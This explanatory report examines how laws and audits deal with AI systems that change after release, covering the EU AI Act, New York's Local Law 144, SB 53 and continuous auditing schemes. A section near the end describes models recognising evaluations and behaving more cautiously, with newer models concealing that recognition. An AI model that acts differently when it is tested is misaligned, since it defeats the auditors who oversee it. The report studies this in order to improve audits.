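Vendors therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly. As Schnurr points out, the scope of the first assessment determines who has to reassess what later. A vendor might write that it "may adopt newer models from the same provider". That clause should not be enough, since it sets no real limit. The Commission will have to settle this question in its guidelines.

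Vendors must also run post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its life to check that it still meets the requirements. Deployers must monitor the system too, following the vendor's instructions, and report risks. Monitoring is required whether or not anyone has identified a substantial modification, so it is the Act's best protection against silent updates. But the Act doesn't specify which tests to run or how often.

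The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, dropped a plan for a binding template for monitoring. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

The omnibus also moved the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules cover systems already on the market before the relevant start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A vendor that sells its first copy of a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to private employers for years without a conformity assessment.

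This gives vendors a reason to release early and then avoid improvements. The regulation doesn't settle whether replacing a rented model is a significant design change. If it is, a model provider could bring an old hiring tool under the Act by pointing an alias to a new model.

### Modified models and the one-third threshold

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act itself doesn't settle who is responsible after another company fine-tunes one. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give an indicative threshold. The company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if

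$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

where C is the amount of computation used in training. If the company can't find out the original figure, the guidelines substitute a fixed one. For models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is then a third of 10²⁵.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so if the original training and the fine-tuning both train all the weights, we can compare them by their token counts. Suppose a company fine-tunes on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens. If the original training used 10 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 3.3 trillion, which is about a million times what the company used.

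Computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Betley and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which would fall far below the threshold. The threshold is meant to spare small companies the paperwork of a model developer, and it suits that purpose better than deciding when someone should test a model again.

When the original provider trains its own model further, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, and the provider's existing duties continue. For models with systemic risk, signatories of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice send the AI Office a Model Report that explains why they consider the model's risks acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The Code's examples include further training, access to new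 tools, a material change in how people use the model, and serious incidents.

If a deliberate change prompts the update, the signatory must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions, including for models that haven't changed. The Code leaves the provider to judge what is material, and it covers systemic risks such as large-scale cyberattacks, not a moderate bias in hiring.

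### New York City's annual audit

Local Law 144 covers tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions about hiring or promotion. An employer can rely on each audit for a year and must publish a summary with its date. For tools that select candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

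If a tool shortlists 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, though federal guidelines have long treated one below 0.8 as a warning sign. The law also has no provision on updates, so it doesn't expressly shorten the year for which an audit is valid, even if the model is replaced the next day.

Even the next annual audit can hide such a change, because auditors normally use historical data from the tool's real use. Suppose the tool shortlists 40% of men throughout the year. The old model shortlists 36% of women for nine months, and its replacement shortlists 24% for the last three. With equal numbers of applicants each month, the rate for women over the whole year is

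$$0.75 \times 36\% + 0.25 \times 24\% = 33\%$$

and the impact ratio is about 0.83. The model now in use has a ratio of 0.60. The auditor would report a figure above 0.8 for a mixture of two models, one of which is gone.

The city's rules also let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer that has already used the tool can rely on such an audit only if it contributes its own data, but the other employers' data can hide the effect of its own documents or settings.

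### California and New York State

SB 53 covers frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The RAISE Act, which was amended to be closer to SB 53, uses nearly the same trigger.

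SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is big enough to report. This makes the criterion public, so outsiders can compare it with what the company does. But two developers could make the same change and reach different conclusions about whether to report it, while both following their own frameworks.

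### One hiring assistant under five rules

Suppose the retailer also uses an assistant that ranks job applicants in New York City and Paris. A vendor sells the assistant and runs it on a frontier model that it requests through an alias. In one month, four things change:

- The model provider repoints the alias to a new model.
- The retailer connects the assistant to its staff performance reviews.
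- The retailer adds a calendar tool that books interviews.
- The retailer fine-tunes the model on 6,000 of its past hiring decisions.

The vendor did not foresee any of this in its initial assessment. The table treats all five rules as already in force and covers only duties that a change triggers.

| Change | EU high-risk rules | EU model rules | Local Law 144 | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
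| New model behind the alias | Arguable: vendor must reassess | Clear: model provider, for the new model | Arguable: retailer must re-audit | Clear: model provider, for the new model |
| Performance reviews | Arguable: retailer must reassess | None | Arguable: retailer must re-audit | None |
| Calendar tool | None if it only books interviews | None | None | None |
| Light fine-tuning | Arguable, probably yes: retailer must reassess | None | Arguable: retailer must re-audit | None |

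The model provider's clear duties arise when it releases the new model. If it released the model in June and switches the alias to it in September, it has no further report to publish in September. If the alias moves to a retrained version of the old model, as deepseek-v4-flash did in July 2026, the provider's duty under SB 53 depends on whether the retraining was substantial.

The vendor needs a new assessment if the new model affects compliance, for example by making the rankings less accurate for older applicants. This applies even though the vendor didn't make the change, because the definition of a substantial modification doesn't depend on who made it. Read literally, Article 25 could make the model provider responsible for the hiring assistant, as a third party that substantially modified it. That would be odd, since the model provider may not know that the assistant exists. It makes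 more sense to hold the vendor responsible, because the vendor chose an alias over a fixed snapshot.

The performance reviews matter if they influence the ranking. If the assistant starts ranking applicants higher because they resemble highly rated staff, it may copy the biases of past managers. A collection of job descriptions would be much less likely to need a new assessment. The calendar tool is harmless in this respect as long as a recruiter chooses whom to interview. If the assistant invites candidates on its own, the tool weakens human oversight. Schnurr lists external tools and greater autonomy among the changes that can affect compliance.

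Fine-tuning on past decisions is the retailer's riskiest change. Schnurr gives retraining on new data, when it alters accuracy across groups, as an example of a change that can affect compliance. If the fine-tuning counts as substantial, the retailer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must do the risk management, documentation and monitoring that it had bought from the vendor. The fine-tuning does not trigger the rules on models, because it uses far too little computation.

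Under Local Law 144, the three arguable cases depend on whether the changed assistant is still the tool the auditor tested. The retailer has a good argument that it is, because the product and its purpose are the same. A rejected applicant could respond that the audit described a different ranking.

Abraham and Bucknall observe that current governance duties apply mainly to the model's weights, while many changes happen elsewhere in the system. The table shows this for the model rules, SB 53 and RAISE. The EU's high-risk rules do cover documents and tools, but they don't apply yet. If all four changes happened in December 2026, the only clear duties would be those of the model provider and the retailer's ordinary annual audit in New York.

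Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that certain deployers in the EU must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and update the assessment if relevant elements change. This duty also starts on 2 December 2027. It mainly covers public bodies and companies that provide public services, so it would apply to a city council but not to the retailer.

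### Compliance and enforcement

Local Law 144 has the longest record, and that record is poor. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 required notices to candidates. This doesn't prove that the others broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and an outsider can't tell whether a company without a report uses such a tool.

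New York State's Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit. The responsible department had received two complaints in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Neither study checked whether an audited tool had changed during its year. A first violation costs an employer at most $500, which is probably much less than an audit costs.

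The EU can impose far larger fines. The omnibus added failure to cooperate under Article 25 to the breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The high-risk rules have no enforcement record yet, and the rules for general-purpose models have only a short one because the Commission's powers to enforce them began in August 2026.

In November, according to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments in response. In an open letter, several civil society groups called on the EU to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called for the ability to verify claims about computation and test results. Without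 that ability, the AI Office can't easily tell whether a provider should have updated its Model Report.

### Calendar rules and change-based rules

A calendar rule like New York City's is easy to follow and check. The employer knows when the next audit is due and pays for one a year, and anyone can compare the published date with today's. The rule also works when nobody knows that the system has changed, which matters because providers don't always announce updates.

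The main objection is that systems don't change once a year. If changes occur at random, λ times a year on average, an audit describes the current version for an average share of its year equal to

$$\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda}}{\lambda}$$

Chauvin and colleagues measured 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a system would stay as audited for an average of 67% of the year after its audit. DeepSeek updated the model behind deepseek-chat nearly six times a year, which would reduce the average to about 17%, or two months. These figures overstate the problem because many changes won't affect hiring bias, but the employer can't tell which ones do without testing.

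Change-based rules focus audits where the risk is by requiring a new audit only when a tool changes. A tool with a new model gets one immediately instead of eleven months later. Facchini favours this approach and would require providers to announce changes and identify the model version in every response.

But under the AI Act, the company that would have to do the reassessment is usually also the one that has to notice the change and judge whether it is significant. Under a strict definition, any update could require new compliance work, and Schnurr warns that companies may then stop improving their systems. The retailer could also lose a valid audit overnight because a model provider redirected an alias.

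Change-based rules currently have a more serious weakness than calendar rules, because they depend on disclosures that providers mostly don't make. A calendar rule still leads to a new test eventually, even if the interval is wrong. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification, but acknowledges that this would add to the burden. The Code of Practice already combines a trigger for material changes with a six-month limit.

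New York City could do something similar at modest cost. It could keep the annual audit, require an earlier one when a tool's underlying model is replaced, and allow perhaps 60 days to complete it. It could also require auditors to calculate impact ratios separately for each model version. Employers would then need to record which version ranked each applicant, which they could do only if the vendor and the model provider pass that information on.

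## Continuous audits of AI companies and their systems

The EU's Code of Practice combines a six-month limit with a trigger for material changes, but this still leaves long gaps for a system whose prompts and filters change every week. Continuous auditing is meant to close those gaps. According to *Auditing of AI* (2024), Minkkinen and colleagues (2022) define it as a nearly real-time electronic system that automatically checks an AI system against norms and standards. They took the idea from financial and IT auditing.

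*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, would extend this to whole companies. Independent auditors would use non-public information to verify the leading AI developers' claims about safety and security. Some co-authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing.

An audit of a whole company also covers systems that outsiders never see. A developer usually runs many versions of its models at once, including internal research models and versions tuned for single customers. An auditor who tests only the flagship product may find it well controlled and miss a riskier version.

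### Checks at three speeds

The proposal matches the timing of each check to how fast its subject changes:

| Speed of change | Examples | When auditors check |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Governance, safety culture, incident response, security | In depth, once or twice a year |
| In steps | Training runs, releases, incidents | After each event |
| Constant | API behaviour, configuration, how people use the system | Continuously, with automatic alerts |

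Slow checks, such as reviews of a company's release tests, may produce the longest-lasting results. An audit of GPT-4o's answers in March 2025 would have been out of date by late April. A finding that OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy would still have been true, and it would have pointed to the problem in advance. But this is easy to see in hindsight, and an auditor could have listed many other missing tests that never mattered.

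### Certificates that lapse

Each certificate would state the configuration it is based on and define which changes are material. A material change would automatically remove the certificate's full status until an auditor had reviewed the change. A simpler option is a certificate that expires on a fixed date. Companies would also warn auditors about planned changes. Similarly, an aviation organization must apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

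Deciding which changes are material is hard. The proposal warns auditors against overreacting but sets no threshold, and it acknowledges that there is no consensus on one. Claude Code's configuration changed six times in 47 days in spring 2026. If every change had counted as material and suspended its certificate for a week-long review, Claude Code would have lacked a valid certificate for 27 of those 47 days, even if it had passed every review.

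Two of the six changes restored a configuration the auditor would already have tested. Exempting them from review would have reduced the gap to 21 days. Srivastava's scheme, which invalidates only the evidence that depends on the changed part, could reduce the disruption further.

### Four levels of assurance

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The cost estimates are very rough.

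| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, training and test logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years | All models, training data and relevant staff, with ongoing monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
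| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly has to trust the company's statements, and the conclusions soon go out of date. At AAL-2 and above, auditors also check that the models they test are the ones the company deploys. Automatic downgrading of certificates is introduced only at AAL-3, which, according to the proposal, would be feasible in early 2027 at the earliest. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

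Repeating an AAL-1 audit every quarter would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million a year, which approaches the cost of continuous access. A company like OpenAI or Anthropic could afford this, and all its customers could rely on the result, but a retailer could not pay this much to audit one assistant.

### Automated checks inside a company

Deployers can automate much cheaper checks of their own systems. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses the same approach for developers. Automated checks find problems as they arise, and auditors don't have to keep asking colleagues for logs. But the company has to maintain the monitoring software, hire people with the right skills and protect a large store of sensitive data.

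The monitoring software also needs auditing, and so does whatever audits it. Minkkinen and colleagues call this a potential infinite regress. A company can limit the problem with fixed reference cases, such as the human-rated answers that Li used to detect a change in the scorer. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes internal auditors as too close to the company to provide credible assurance on their own.

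In 2024 the field still lacked clear standards and technical tools for continuous auditing, according to *AuditMAI* (2024). The European standards body ETSI has since published a specification, ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). The method, known as CABCA, has five steps:

1. The company translates each requirement into a measurable quantity, with a threshold and a schedule.
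2. Software collects evidence, such as logs and test results.
3. It compares the measurements with the thresholds.
4. It issues a report and updates the system's status.
5. The company corrects any failure, and the next round checks whether the correction worked.

A round can start on a schedule, when the company deploys a new model, or after an event such as a security anomaly. In one of ETSI's invented examples, software predicts demand for an online shop. A daily check compares recent sales data with the training data, using the population stability index:

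$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here p is the share of category i in the training data and q is its share now. If toys made up half of sales in the training data and make up three quarters now, the index is 0.27. ETSI's example has the same value, with a limit of 0.20. After three days above the limit, the system becomes temporarily "non-conformant", and the company has about a week to retrain the model. Deploying the retrained model then starts another round.

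This check is fast, but it measures the data going into the model, not the accuracy of its forecasts, which may still be good when the index is high or bad when it is low. The company being audited also leads the choice of metrics and thresholds, so it could choose ones that are easy to pass.

Outside review can reduce that risk. ETSI describes a "living certificate", which a certification body can renew or revoke automatically based on a continuous stream of evidence. Knoblauch, of the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, proposed a similar system with tamper-proof data collection and separate roles for those involved. These safeguards protect the measurements, but someone still has to judge whether the company is measuring the right thing.

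ETSI's method also lets one company's assessment query another's. The retailer's software could check each morning whether the model provider's assessment was still valid, which would partly solve the problem of silent updates. This works only if providers publish that status, and the EU's AI Act doesn't require the method. Knoblauch and Großmann have proposed extending the method to general-purpose models.

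There is little evidence on how well CABCA works. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (2025) describes a proof of concept on a system that answers questions about medical images. A trial on one research system can't show how well the method would work on a commercial assistant whose model and tools belong to other companies.

### One tool update, from trigger to rollback

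ETSI's other example is a customer support assistant that must not reveal personal data. Software scans its output every week and whenever the company deploys a new version. At most 0.5% of outputs may contain personal data, and the assistant in the example passes with a measured rate of 0.3%.

Suppose the retailer adopts this rule for its own assistant. The courier then updates its parcel-tracking tool, which now returns the recipient's phone number as well as the delivery date. The tool's name and description stay the same.

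| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Inventory | The retailer has listed its model, prompt, filters, documents and tools. The courier hosts the parcel tool, so the retailer can't pin it. |
| Baseline | In March the auditor found personal data in 0.3% of answers and saved the tool's replies to a set of test requests. |
| Monitoring | Software repeats those requests every morning and scans a sample of answers every week. |
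| Trigger | On Wednesday morning the replies contain a new field. |
| Targeted re-audit | The retailer tests 3,000 parcel questions and finds personal data in 42 answers, or 1.4%. |
| Decision | The rate is above the limit, so parcel tracking loses its certificate. Refund advice keeps its own, because it doesn't use the tool. |
| Rollback | The retailer can't restore the courier's old version. It switches parcel tracking off, adds code that removes the phone number, and repeats the test. |
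| New baseline | The assistant passes, and the auditor saves the new replies for future comparison. |

The model was the same and the tool could take no new actions, so a targeted test was enough.

Under ETSI's schedule alone, the retailer would have found the problem later. It hadn't deployed anything, so only the weekly scan would have applied, and that would have run, on average, three and a half days after the update. With 10,000 parcel questions a day, about 490 answers would have revealed personal data in that time. The daily replay reduces the expected number to about 70.

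Sample size matters too. If ETSI's 0.3% came from 3 cases in 1,000 outputs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.8% (at 95% confidence), well above the 0.5% limit. ETSI expects companies to document such uncertainty, but its example compares 0.3% with the limit without accounting for it.

### Company audits tried in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran the broadest trial of company-level assessment so far. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public report on all four.

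The trial examined risks from AI agents inside the companies during one four-week period. METR expected these risks to increase substantially within months and designed the process to be repeated regularly, whether or not a company had released a new model. It tentatively planned another round for late 2026. One round can't show whether repeated assessments detect changes reliably.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture would do this at Anthropic and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. These evaluators would be able to watch models during training, follow release decisions and talk to employees.

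METR followed in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The team had six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster.

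This was a real test of deep access, but redaction prevents outsiders from fully checking the reasoning. It also makes it harder to tell when the result goes out of date, because readers don't know all the facts the result depends on.

Companies' own risk reports can also cover later models. In a review of an Anthropic report, METR (2025) notes the company's argument that its assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. Anthropic similarly argued in its February 2026 report that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model.

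This approach avoids a new assessment for every minor release, but someone has to decide which models it covers. A model that is less capable overall can still be better at one dangerous task. The original assessment also has to be sound. In its first review of that section, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR later published an updated review.

These trials tested deep access and company-wide assessment. There appears to be no public example of a frontier developer holding a certificate that automatically lapses after a material change.

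### Independence and access

Continuous auditing requires auditors and companies to work together for years, which can make auditors less willing to criticize. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who called embedding auditors in companies "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, warned that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks become friends with the people they assess.

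But Chiodo also argued that auditors need access to people more than to documents, since a million documents can be as useless as none. Some contact between auditors and company staff is therefore unavoidable. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes mandatory waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a ban on lead auditors holding shares in a company they audit. At AAL-3, a separate oversight body would read the unredacted reports and could inspect the audit. That seems the most useful safeguard, because it adds reviewers who don't work alongside the company's staff.

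METR has been unusually open about how its relationships with the companies affected its work. In the four-company trial, each company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its information. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR stands by its conclusions.

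Payment creates another conflict. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that Accenture already uses Claude Code more than any other Anthropic customer. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government funding would be better but notes that neither exists yet. This arrangement wouldn't qualify as an AAL-3 audit under *Frontier AI Auditing*, which would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

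Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) relays a Reuters report that, in negotiations, both companies sought control over what auditors publish, citing confidential information. Amodei has said that Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The rule is sensible, but outsiders can't check whether a company follows it unless someone independent sees the redacted text.

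Even an unredacted report achieves little if nobody acts on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may have little effect if companies give little weight to the findings when making decisions. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) makes a similar point about audits in general, which only produce information for others to use. Automatic downgrading would help if customers or regulators treat a downgraded certificate as a reason to stop using the system.

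### Tests that models learn or recognize

An auditor who tests a system every week with 500 new questions needs 26,000 questions a year, but reusing the same 500 gives the company more chances to train on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. Auditors can also add distinctive "canary" data to the test. If a model later reproduces this data, the company has probably trained on the test.

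Secure testing environments could prevent the company from seeing the questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with protected hardware, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Until such environments work for commercial models, auditors should keep a second set of questions for occasional use, as in the re-audits described earlier.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognized the person. Newer models do not, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

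This could affect embedded evaluators in particular, because they use company equipment and may look like employees to the model. Recognition can also distort comparisons between two audits. If a model recognizes a share r of the tests and never fails those, while failing a share f of the rest, the measured failure rate is

$$(1-r)\,f$$

If f is 4%, the auditor measures 4% when the model recognizes no tests and 2% when it recognizes half of them. A new version that is better at recognizing tests could therefore seem twice as safe without behaving any better for ordinary users.

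Chiodo suggested sampling the model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors can reduce both problems by sending planned tests through ordinary customer accounts and comparing the results with samples of real conversations. Neither method guarantees that a model hasn't recognized the test, and Steinhardt acknowledged that the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

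### Yearly audits of pinned versions

Continuous auditing is unnecessary for a system that rarely changes. Suppose a full audit costs c, harmful changes occur λ times a year, and each one causes damage at a rate of h per year until an audit finds it. If audits take place every T years and always find the problem, each harmful change lasts for about T/2 years on average. The total yearly cost is then

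$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda h T}{2}$$

which is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda h}}$$

For example, if an audit costs €20,000, a harmful change occurs every two years, and the damage accumulates at €500,000 a year, the best interval between audits is about five months. If pinning the model, documents and tools makes harmful changes ten times rarer, the best interval is about 15 months, and a yearly audit is frequent enough. At the original rate of change, an automated check that costs €5 would be worth running about every two days, if it could find the same problems.

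Yearly audits suit a bank that runs a downloaded model on its own computers, though the bank should still watch for changes in what customers ask. Yearly audits also use up fewer test questions than continuous ones and give auditors less time to become friends with the staff.

The retailer can pin less of its system, so it could audit the parts it controls once a year and run daily checks on the rest. But it shouldn't keep an old version just to avoid an audit, because a pinned system misses security fixes.
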